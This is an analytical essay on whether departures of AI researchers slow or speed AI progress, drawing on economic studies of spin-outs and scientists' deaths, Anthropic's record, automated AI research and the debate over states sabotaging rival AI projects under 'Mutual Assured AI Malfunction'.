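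The two studies differ on what the survivors lose. In medicine, close collaborators did not fare significantly worse than casual ones, and sharing the star's subject mattered more. Among inventors, close collaboration mattered a great deal, and those who had only cited the deceased's patents suffered no significant harm. A lab that loses a source of ideas can get some of them back from publications or from other people who think along the same lines, but it can restore a lost working partnership only by bringing the partners back together, as OpenAI may have done when it rehired several founders of Thinking Machines at once.

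Neither loss looks large compared with how quickly AI labs overtake each other. If a lab with a two-month lead slowed down by 8%, as if every researcher there had been a coauthor of one of the stars who died, a competitor at full speed would take 25 months to catch up. Even then, the frontier would be only two months late. This estimate leaves out the work that the missing person would have done, which could be most of the loss. It also relies on averages, and Jaravel and colleagues found a much larger effect when the inventor who died was among the most cited 2%.

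The damage from losing a key researcher might appear sooner in AI. In medicine it took three to four years to become statistically significant, but a typical federal grant there lasts three to five years, and coauthors could keep working from the star's last ideas for a while. Among inventors, the damage built up slowly mainly in technologies where patents take a long time. AI labs release new models every few months, so they would have less old work to draw on.

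### When people change jobs instead

Studies of researchers' deaths are better evidence about how a departure affects former teammates than about how it affects the frontier, because the field keeps the skills of a researcher who only changes jobs. Even for her old lab, the effects differ. The lab loses her work, as it would if she had died, but it also has to compete with what she does next. She may, however, have had time to hand over her projects before leaving.

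For those teammates, a colleague's move to a competitor can be nearly as final as a death, because people at competing AI labs can't openly share unpublished work. Academic scientists, by contrast, often keep writing papers together after one of them changes university, and many of the partnerships that Jaravel and colleagues studied crossed company boundaries.

Losing a leading researcher, even to death, does not necessarily slow a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field but outsiders published markedly more.

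*Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) uses census records that link employees to their employers to study American lawyers, and separates people who leave to found companies from those who join existing ones. A 2009 draft, *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?*, relates revenue per employee at law firms in ten large states to the number and pay of the people who had left over five years. Departures to established firms had no significant effect. Each departure to a new firm was associated with a fall of $269 in revenue per employee, or about $23,000 in total for an average firm of 85 people.

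The averages combine junior and senior staff, who differed greatly. In the draft, an 85-person firm lost about $193,000 in revenue when someone who earned between $100,000 and $300,000 left for a new firm, and about $1 million when the leaver earned between $300,000 and $5 million. The higher earners were less likely to leave, but more likely to join a new firm if they did. By the draft's estimates, a 35-year-old man with ten years at his firm had a 5.8% chance of leaving in a given year if he earned $100,000, and a 3.8% chance if he earned $300,000. If he left, his chance of joining a new firm was 16.6% at the lower salary and 21.8% at the higher one.

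Campbell and colleagues attribute the damage to what departing employees can take with them or rebuild. A lawyer who founds a firm can bring clients and colleagues and benefit from the old firm's reputation. A lawyer who joins an established firm has less use for these, because the new employer has its own. The founders of AI spin-outs such as Anthropic and Thinking Machines also bring colleagues and benefit from the old lab's reputation.

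AI labs differ from law firms in their reliance on chips and in how departures affect their customers. Campbell and colleagues argue that an employer has an advantage over staff who need assets they can't rebuild elsewhere, and a large stock of chips is such an asset. Investors have weakened that advantage by giving well-known researchers money for their own chips, though seldom enough to match a frontier lab. Law firms also lose revenue as soon as clients follow a departing partner. Anthropic had no product to sell for its first two years, so OpenAI can't have lost customers to it in that time, whether or not OpenAI's research slowed.

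The results for lawyers also may not show cause and effect. Campbell and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms. But a firm that is starting to decline may lose its best partners because they see the decline coming. To avoid counting mergers as departures, the researchers also left out firms that lost more than 20 people from one pay band to new or established firms in a single year. This would have removed some of the mass walkouts that matter most to anyone worried about an AI lab.

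Teams that move together seem to keep the benefits of their shared experience. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, tracks American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who had depended on teamwork produced fewer patents afterwards, and the patents had less impact. But former collaborators often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. So when a group leaves together, as Anthropic's founders did, it may harm the old lab more than other departures do, but harm the field less.

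### Whether chips matter more than people

One objection is that a lab can lose almost any researcher without slowing much, as long as it keeps its chips. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, computing power accounts for most of the performance at the frontier, so any one researcher would seem to matter little.

Their result is more consistent with the view that people matter than it first appears. Every lab in the frontier group had a skilled team. If all the teams are roughly equally good, differences in skill can't explain much of the difference between their models, even if no lab could train a good model without such a team. A regression on labs that have kept enough of their experts therefore doesn't show what would happen to one that lost them. It also doesn't show what would happen to a lab that lost its computing power, since nobody has observed a frontier lab that kept its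 team and lost its chips.

Chips and good judgment also make each other more useful. A good researcher can't test many ideas with few chips. A lab with poor judgment wastes much of its computing budget, so good judgment becomes more valuable as that budget grows. That helps to explain why labs that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing still compete for individual researchers.

Still, having many chips limits how much a departure can slow a lab. A large lab can try several approaches at once, so it doesn't need one person to pick the right one. It can also repeat a lost experiment at a cost that would ruin a small company. The argument that departures cause delay is strongest when a lab loses several people who worked closely together on its main model, and weakest when a famous scientist leaves a company that has others working on the same problem.

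### Research that AI does itself

A newer objection is that AI now does part of the research, so labs need people less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

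If these figures mean what they seem to, a departure should do less damage than it used to. The AI stays when a researcher leaves, and the lab can run more copies of it to cover her work. Automation may also leave less know-how unwritten. People have to write down what they want an AI agent to do, and the agent's logs record what it tried, including the failures. A newcomer could search those logs instead of needing to ask the researcher who left.

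But the share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of who decides what to build. A researcher might choose an experiment, explain it to Claude and reject the first two attempts, and Claude would still have written all the code. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and humans still supervise that work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Both companies also sell the models whose abilities they describe.

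Agents have looked less capable in outside tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed at the research beyond the engineering, which is what a lab would miss most if a senior researcher left.

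An AI lab whose researchers write much more code won't necessarily finish models much faster either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. They studied software in general, and an AI lab might do better.

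Automation could make a lab more dependent on a few people. If a researcher who directs a hundred agents leaves, someone less experienced has to direct them, and the agents can waste computing much faster than a team of junior staff could. If Jeff Dean's unproven claim about his team's productivity is true, losing any member of Discovery Loop would be a major setback.

So automation protects a lab well against losing the people who run experiments, but much less well against losing the people who decide which ones to run. The labs' hiring suggests that they agree. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired senior researchers from Google in the same year that they reported how much of their research AI could do.

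## The view that departures spread know-how and speed AI up

When a researcher leaves one AI lab to start another, the field keeps her skills and may even gain from the move. Her former colleagues still know most of what she taught them, and now a second group learns it too. Investors who had no way into the first lab can put money into the second. The first lab, which could once take its time over a model, now has to worry that another lab will finish one sooner. If these gains outweigh the damage to her old lab, her departure speeds AI up, whether she left for money, for freedom or because she thought the lab was reckless. In that case, even someone who wants AI to slow down would speed it up by founding a safer lab.

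### Fairchild and its offspring

The classic example is Fairchild Semiconductor. Eight leading employees of Shockley Transistor left in 1957 after a conflict with management and a disagreement over silicon transistors. They founded Fairchild with backing from a Long Island defence contractor, which later used its right to buy the company. Fairchild co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip, and led the semiconductor industry along with Texas Instruments.

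*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) counts 24 companies that came out of Fairchild. Two groups left in 1961 to found Amelco and Signetics because Gordon Moore, the head of research, did not see how much integrated circuits could do. Charles Sporck, the head of production, went to National Semiconductor in 1967, frustrated by a distant owner that gave him little recognition and few stock options. Moore left in 1968 to found Intel with Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild, partly because the company couldn't turn its research into products. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, founded AMD in 1969 after clashing with a new boss from Motorola. National later produced nine spin-outs of its own, and Intel produced six. Fairchild declined for years and ceased to be an independent chipmaker in 1987.

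The departures hurt Fairchild badly, though they were as much a symptom of its troubles as a cause. Chip-making probably gained, because the people who left built things Fairchild had neglected. Klepper and Thompson found similar cases in other industries. The laser company Spectra-Physics looked into a miniature version of one of its lasers and decided against it. A research manager from the project left to help found Uniphase, and the work led to hand-held scanners.

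### How a disagreement becomes a company

Klepper and Thompson built a mathematical model of such splits. A company chooses a strategy, x, but nobody knows the best one, θ. The company is worth A − (x − θ)², so its value falls as x moves away from θ. Its managers gather evidence about θ, tell one another what they have learned, and adopt a weighted average of their views. Each manager compares that average with the strategy he would have picked. Once the square of the gap reaches k, the cost of starting a company, he leaves.

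Suppose four managers think the right strategy is 4 and a fifth thinks it is 9. If they all have an equal say, the company picks the average, 5, and the fifth manager believes it is losing (9 − 5)², or 16. Starting a new company would cost him 20, so he stays. Then a new chief executive cuts his say from a fifth to a tenth. The strategy moves to 4.5, he now believes the loss is 20.25, and he resigns. In several industries, spin-outs become more common around takeovers or changes of chief executive.

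The disagreement lasts only because the fifth manager has better information than his colleagues and they don't realise it. If everyone knew how reliable everyone else's evidence was, their views would converge and nobody would leave. Managers at young companies haven't yet seen enough to disagree about, and those at old companies have seen enough to agree, so both kinds of company lose few people this way. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law, spin-outs became more frequent until the parent company was about 14 years old, then less frequent. That decline depends on the best strategy staying the same. In AI it keeps changing, so departures from the labs may never decline.

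Successful companies also produce more spin-outs than weak ones, so a lab whose employees keep leaving to found companies isn't necessarily a bad lab. Their spin-outs also tend to outperform other start-ups.

Investors have greatly reduced k, the cost of starting a company, for well-known AI researchers. If k were only 15 for the fifth manager, he would leave without waiting for the new chief executive. But when starting a company costs less, people leave over smaller disagreements, so the average spin-out improves less on what its parent was already doing.

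The model can't establish that spin-outs speed up a whole field. Klepper and Thompson assume that the dissident knows more than his colleagues, and they admit that this all but guarantees his company will do well. Their case histories cover prominent spin-outs and rely partly on the founders' own testimony, so they largely miss the people who left over a bad idea and failed. Klepper and Thompson also leave out competition between a spin-out and its parent, which is half of the argument about AI. And many founders wanted to carry on with an old technology that the parent was giving up rather than develop a new one, as Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*.

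### Why California lets people leave

How soon a dissident can compete with his old employer depends on the law. Many American employers ask staff to sign non-compete agreements, promising not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. California does not enforce these agreements. Its code, as quoted by Vanderbilt Law School, voids any contract that stops a person "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind."

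Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district outside Boston, where Massachusetts enforced them. In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology workers as Silicon Valley. By 1975 the Valley was about 15% ahead, and over the next 15 years it created three times as many new technology jobs as Route 128. In an average year of the 1970s, more than 35% of the staff at the Valley's electronics firms changed jobs, each taking some unwritten know-how to the next employer. California's lawmakers did not plan this effect when they adopted the rule in the 1870s as part of the state's new legal code.

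Gilson also explains why companies wouldn't have chosen such a rule for themselves. Each would like to keep its own engineers and hire everyone else's. If companies could hold on to their staff, most would, and know-how wouldn't spread. California takes that option away from all of them at once. The San Francisco Fed, a branch of the American central bank, notes that job-hopping may help a region innovate while working against the interests of individual firms.

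Anthropic's founders used this freedom to launch their company within weeks of leaving OpenAI. An enforceable one-year non-compete would have kept them out of the field until the end of 2021.

Gilson compares two regions that differed in much more than one law. AnnaLee Saxenian, whose history of the two he relies on, thought culture explained their different outcomes, because engineers around Boston expected to spend a career with one employer. Gilson replies that the law helped shape the culture. His figures also measure jobs and exports, so they show which region did better but don't show whether technology as a whole advanced faster. Some of Silicon Valley's gain may have come at Boston's expense.

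He also warns that a company has less reason to pay for an invention if its staff can leave with the know-how. This risk hasn't visibly discouraged the AI labs. OpenAI keeps raising its computing budget, even though California law lets its researchers leave and compete with it the next day.

### When a star makes room for others

A departure might also help a field if the eminent person who left had been holding others back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay and colleagues, compared 3,076 narrow fields in the life sciences in which one of 452 star scientists had died early with similar fields whose stars had lived. After the deaths, the stars' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected fields, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, the rise added more papers than the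 fall removed. Total output rose by about 5%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on more recent ideas, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, who do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Most of the newcomers entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star.

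This is weaker support for the view than it looks. The newcomers didn't publish more overall but wrote in the star's field instead of elsewhere, so science changed direction without speeding up. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research needs costly, specialised equipment, because insiders are likely to control access to it. They also leave open whether their findings apply to research in companies. Frontier AI research is costly and done in companies. A star who leaves an AI lab is also still alive and famous, and often better funded than before, so she may deter challengers as much as ever.

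### Anthropic and the end of GPT-4's lead

Anthropic is the clearest test of this view in AI. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus replaced it. The lead then changed hands much faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from Anthropic, took the lead in June 2024 and held it for 84 days, until OpenAI's o1-mini replaced it.

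So a group can leave the leading lab and, in a little over three years, release a better model than any of that lab's. This is good evidence that departures can create a second lab at the frontier, but much weaker evidence that they sped up AI as a whole, because nobody knows what would have happened if the same seven people had stayed. OpenAI might have used their help to release a model better than GPT-4 in 2023. Or conflict between them and Sam Altman might have continued, and OpenAI might have released less.

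Anthropic's direct contribution to the frontier in 2024 was probably modest. Claude 3 Opus is not on Epoch AI's list of the longest leads, the shortest of which is 58 days, so another model must have passed it within about two months. If that model came from a different lab and would have come out on the same day without Claude 3 Opus, then Claude 3 Opus brought forward the arrival of a model better than GPT-4 by at most two months.

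By June 2026 Anthropic's direct contribution to the frontier was close to nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error, so the frontier would have been in the same place without Anthropic's model. If Anthropic has made AI progress much faster, it has done so mainly by making other labs hurry or giving them something to copy.

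A new technique explains the 2024 acceleration in AI progress at least as well as a new competitor does. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier improved by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came less than two months after the release of Claude 3 Opus, but it also roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. METR's separate measure, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, sped up in October 2024, just after o1-mini. Competition may have pushed OpenAI to finish o1-mini sooner, but OpenAI probably began the research well before Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared. Epoch's index is also very uncertain for models from before 2023, so its estimate of the slower early pace is less reliable.

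Even the faster turnover at the top is hard to interpret. Epoch AI counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader, and some of the changes were OpenAI overtaking itself, as when o1 replaced o1-mini. The index also goes by release dates, and a lab with a rival close behind may release a model that it would otherwise have tested for another two months. Users would then get the model sooner even though the research had gone no faster.

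Anthropic also differs from Signetics and Uniphase, whose founders rescued ideas that their employers had neglected. OpenAI had not neglected large language models when Anthropic's founders left, and it went on to build GPT-4 without them. The quarrel was over control and safety, so the world did not need Anthropic to get the technology. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs fits the Fairchild pattern better, because he thinks the leading labs are pursuing the wrong approach altogether. If he is right, his departure from Meta may speed AI up far more than Anthropic did, but AMI Labs has not yet shown that he is.

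### Divided chips and quiet labs

A spin-out also divides scarce people and chips. Two labs with half the chips each can't train as large a model as one lab with all of them, and computing accounts for most of the performance at the frontier. The two labs also repeat many of each other's failed experiments, since neither tells the other what went wrong. According to Gilson, the founder of a Silicon Valley start-up could subcontract virtually everything except the idea. An AI founder can similarly rent chips, but a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of them.

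New investors don't fully solve this problem, because their money adds to the world's computing only if chipmakers expand production in response. Until then, a spin-out bids for the same chips as everyone else. Most neolabs are too small for this to matter. The 29 counted by The Economist raised less than half as much in total as OpenAI committed to spend on computing for 2026. They have probably taken a larger share of the frontier labs' senior researchers than of those labs' chips. Anthropic, which is far larger, competes for both researchers and chips.

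Dividing the field adds variety, because two labs are more likely to try different approaches than one large lab, which may use nearly all its chips on the approach its leaders prefer. This variety is more useful when nobody knows which approach will work, as Ilya Sutskever believes is true again now, than when everyone is scaling up the same one.

Many neolabs have released very little, and a lab that publishes and sells nothing gives its competitors little to learn from or fear. But it is too early to judge them by this, since Anthropic had no public product when it was two years old either. Know-how can also spread without a release, as when some founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI with whatever they had learned since leaving.

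### The charge of feeding a race

The best defence of Anthropic's founders is probably that they held Claude back in 2022 and OpenAI started the race anyway, which suggests that the other labs would have hurried without Anthropic. Dario Amodei also hoped that competitors would become more like Anthropic. If they do, a careful lab like Anthropic might be worth having even if it makes AI arrive somewhat sooner.

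When he resigned, Jacob Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. According to Singh, he argued that competition between developers could make it harder for them to put safety first, and he called for more coordination between companies and governments. On this view, a careful lab that has to keep up with careless ones will gradually become less careful. Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow down alone, which gives the worry some support.

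The founders' restraint in 2022 also doesn't excuse what they did later. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it took the lead from a model that had held it for almost a year. A company that only wanted to set an example could have stayed slightly behind. The founders could reply that nobody copies a losing lab, and that customers and governments listen to the companies with the best models. That may be true, but any company in a race would make the same argument.

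Amodei's argument works only if competitors copy Anthropic's caution more than they respond to its speed. The best evidence for it would be a burdensome safety practice that OpenAI or Google adopted because Anthropic had it first. Such influence seems to have limits. Anthropic lost the federal government's business in 2026 over its restrictions on military use, while Google DeepMind had a Pentagon contract that led Alex Turner to resign.

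## The view that states would sabotage rival AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments will attack foreign AI projects, or at least threaten to, once a rival seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government would make such an attack to cause delay, which is usually a side effect when a lab loses researchers to a competitor, and it would have little reason to stop at one company. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI labs with training data.

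They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would have fired back.

### The forecast and the policy

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a forecast of how Hendrycks and colleagues think states will behave by default, without any treaty. In their forecast, a state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence will fear for its own survival, and it will be able to follow the rival's project and disrupt it. Because governments know this about one another, none will dare to make a bid for dominance.

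*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, also recommends ways to make the standoff safer. Under its main measures, governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and agree on an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe. They would also accept inspections and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The original proposal also includes building data centres away from cities.

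Hendrycks and colleagues could be right that states would sabotage rival AI projects even if the policy they recommend is a bad idea. An American official who expects China to attack data centres might decide to defend them better, which is close to the opposite of that policy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues mixes the forecast with the policy. A commenter who defended MAIM under their essay agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

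### Whether a rival's superintelligence threatens survival

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control could endanger everyone. Promises wouldn't help much, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

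But perhaps no country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, and they think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a huge one during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI doing AI research entirely by itself. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

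Michael Mazarr, one of three analysts at the American research institute RAND who wrote an early critique of MAIM, doubts that the change will be so sudden. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant AI's discoveries would need testing and its inventions would need factories, so a lead in AI might take years to become a military advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that even a superintelligence might fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and that a few dozen surviving warheads would be a strong deterrent.

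These are good reasons to doubt that one country could take over the world with AI, but the forecast of sabotage depends on what leaders believe. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts don't currently see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. Delaney thinks that could change as AI improves, and sees about a 70% chance that China will come to believe an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave it with almost no power.

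### Whether a state could see it coming

A government that wants to stop a foreign project at the right moment must know how far along it is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that governments won't know. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but an advance may come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply to the critique.

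A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack a project that didn't exist. Or they might miss a new model design and find out about a Chinese superintelligence too late. AI Frontiers also describes how fear of an attack could lead to one. A government that expects an attack because its rival thinks that government is close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first. The spying meant to reassure both sides also looks much like stealing secrets to get ahead.

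Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of the policy, since inspections and regular talks would presumably reduce mistakes. It is a weaker defence of the forecast, because governments that can't tell which projects are dangerous may attack harmless ones or fail to attack dangerous ones, and a state can't avoid an attack by behaving well if its rival can't see it doing so.

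Governments would also have to agree on what counts as going too far. Hendrycks proposes the intelligence recursion as a red line, with thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher that gives only the author's own views, objects that this line comes very late and that a lab could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections might help, but under MAIM, states would rely on the threat of sabotage to get them, and a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs those inspections to detect.

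Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no country has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

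When research is automated in small steps, it is hard to say at what point a foreign government should become alarmed. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's research, though others may define "leads" differently. That is not yet the fully automated research that Hendrycks had in mind, but the threshold for alarm could be 50%, 90% or the point at which no human checks the work.

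### How long a disruption would last

MAIM's critics mostly accept that a capable state could damage an AI project, but they doubt that the damage would last. MIRI notes that developers can restart from an earlier saved version of a model. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. An attacker would have to reach a great many sites to stop American AI as a whole, and Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

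Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is much easier to disrupt than this suggests. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most labs is poor. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country that tried to protect itself against all of this would fall behind while doing so.

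An attacker may not need to cause a long delay. If China is six months behind and can delay American labs by six months while its own keep working, it catches up and no longer has to fear an American monopoly. MIRI's objection that sabotage only delays a project is therefore weaker for a country close behind the leader than for one like Russia, which has little hope of catching up. The same delay also matters much more during a recursion than before one.

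How much sabotage slows AI as a whole depends on whether the follower is slowed too. If China slows all the American labs and leaves its own alone, the frontier is delayed by no more than the American lead, just as a second lab limits the delay when the first one stops. If both countries sabotage each other, neither can make up for the other's lost time. An advance that would have taken 12 months takes 16 if each country loses a quarter of its speed, and the delay grows for as long as the sabotage continues.

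In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly while both kept making progress at a reduced speed, according to a MIRI essay. The essay's author had not seen a game in which attacks stopped AI development, even when they were unrestricted. This is weak evidence, because a game's outcome depends on what its designers and players think sabotage can do, but it suggests that a long mutual slowdown is at least as plausible as a halt.

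### The delay to Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. Iran is a useful test because foreign governments attacked both its equipment and its scientists over many years.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. MIRI estimates that it affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In 2012 the New York Times reported that, by the Obama administration's internal estimates, the damage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

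People can agree on how many machines broke and still disagree about how much time Iran lost. Suppose a plant has 9,000 centrifuges and 1,000 of them fail. If the plant needs every machine, its output falls by about 11% until it replaces them. If it has more machines than it can use, it loses almost nothing. If its engineers stop work for a year to look for a fault they don't understand, it loses a year, even though most machines are fine. Any estimate also depends on how quickly Iran would have expanded without the attack, which nobody could observe.

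Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program also differed after American air strikes on its enrichment sites in June 2025. A leaked early assessment by US military intelligence put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon soon announced that it was one to two years.

The attacks on scientists are harder to defend as a way of causing delay. Assassins killed four people linked to Iran's nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and in November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of the country's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. Within days, the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, far above the level that power stations normally use. In April 2021, after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It had been running centrifuges for well over a decade, so many people knew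 how to do it. The killings may still have slowed weapons design, which outsiders can't observe as easily as enrichment. But they also gave Iranian politicians who wanted to speed up the programme a reason to do so.

Killing scientists is also unlawful in most circumstances. In peacetime a government has no general right to kill another country's civilians, and in war the law protects them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross reported that legal experts generally thought weapons scientists kept this protection, though some doubted it would hold for a person whose knowledge could decide a war. Defenders of killing nuclear scientists argue that a nuclear bomb would kill far more people. That argument would be much weaker for AI researchers, most of whom work on products that millions of civilians use. Delaney still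 includes killing leading AI researchers among the things China might do, though he thinks it much less likely than cyberattacks.

### Copies, chips and people

Sabotage might delay an AI lab less than it delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A trained model is a file, and a lab can keep copies in several places. Other labs also know most of the methods. If an attack disabled one American company, its researchers could join another within weeks, as researchers already do for better pay, and the second company probably has its own chips. Iran had a single national programme, with no domestic competitor to hire its staff and continue the work.

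Chips can't be copied like files, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. An attack that destroyed many chips, or stopped new ones from arriving, would therefore probably delay AI longer than one that damaged models or drove away researchers. It would also affect more than one lab, because the labs buy chips from many of the same suppliers. The German science departments that recovered from wartime bombing are a poor guide to how labs would recover from losing chips, because those departments depended much less on their equipment.

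A government could avoid much of this trouble by stealing a rival's model instead, so one that can steal what it needs has less reason to sabotage anything. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay says theft is arguably a kind of "maiming", because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But the victim still has its model and can keep improving it. Theft might make the thief feel safer without slowing AI, and it could speed AI up by giving the thief a better model to start from.

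### Whether the threat would deter

Even if a state could cause a long delay, its threat to do so might not persuade anyone to stop. In a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued that giving up an AI project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to an attack. By that reasoning, a country should continue, because stopping leaves it without superintelligence, whereas if it continues, an attack may fail and it may win.

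MIRI uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will regret the plan even if it succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is denial, so it deters only if failure looks nearly certain. A government that wanted a stronger threat would have to add punishment by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which could start a war.

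Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can slow a determined rival without stopping it. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid the worst attacks. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended. Their reply is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the original forecast that no power would dare to try for dominance.

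The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace lasted when neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

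Hendrycks and Khoja say critics judge MAIM as if it worked by retaliation, like nuclear deterrence, when it works by preemption. Sabotage disrupts a project even if nobody can prove who did it, which answers the objection that attacks on AI would be hard to trace. But a country that guesses who attacked it can still hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggression, arguing that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. Governments don't yet see it that way, and training a large model is currently a normal commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

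Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China comes to fear an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The product is about 25%, which he gives as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his own definitions, though, the six-month delay happens before the United States decides whether to back down, so the chance of that delay alone should be 42%. Both figures leave out the case in which a threat alone makes the United States slow down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone can find each step of the argument more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

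### Why nobody seems to have done it yet

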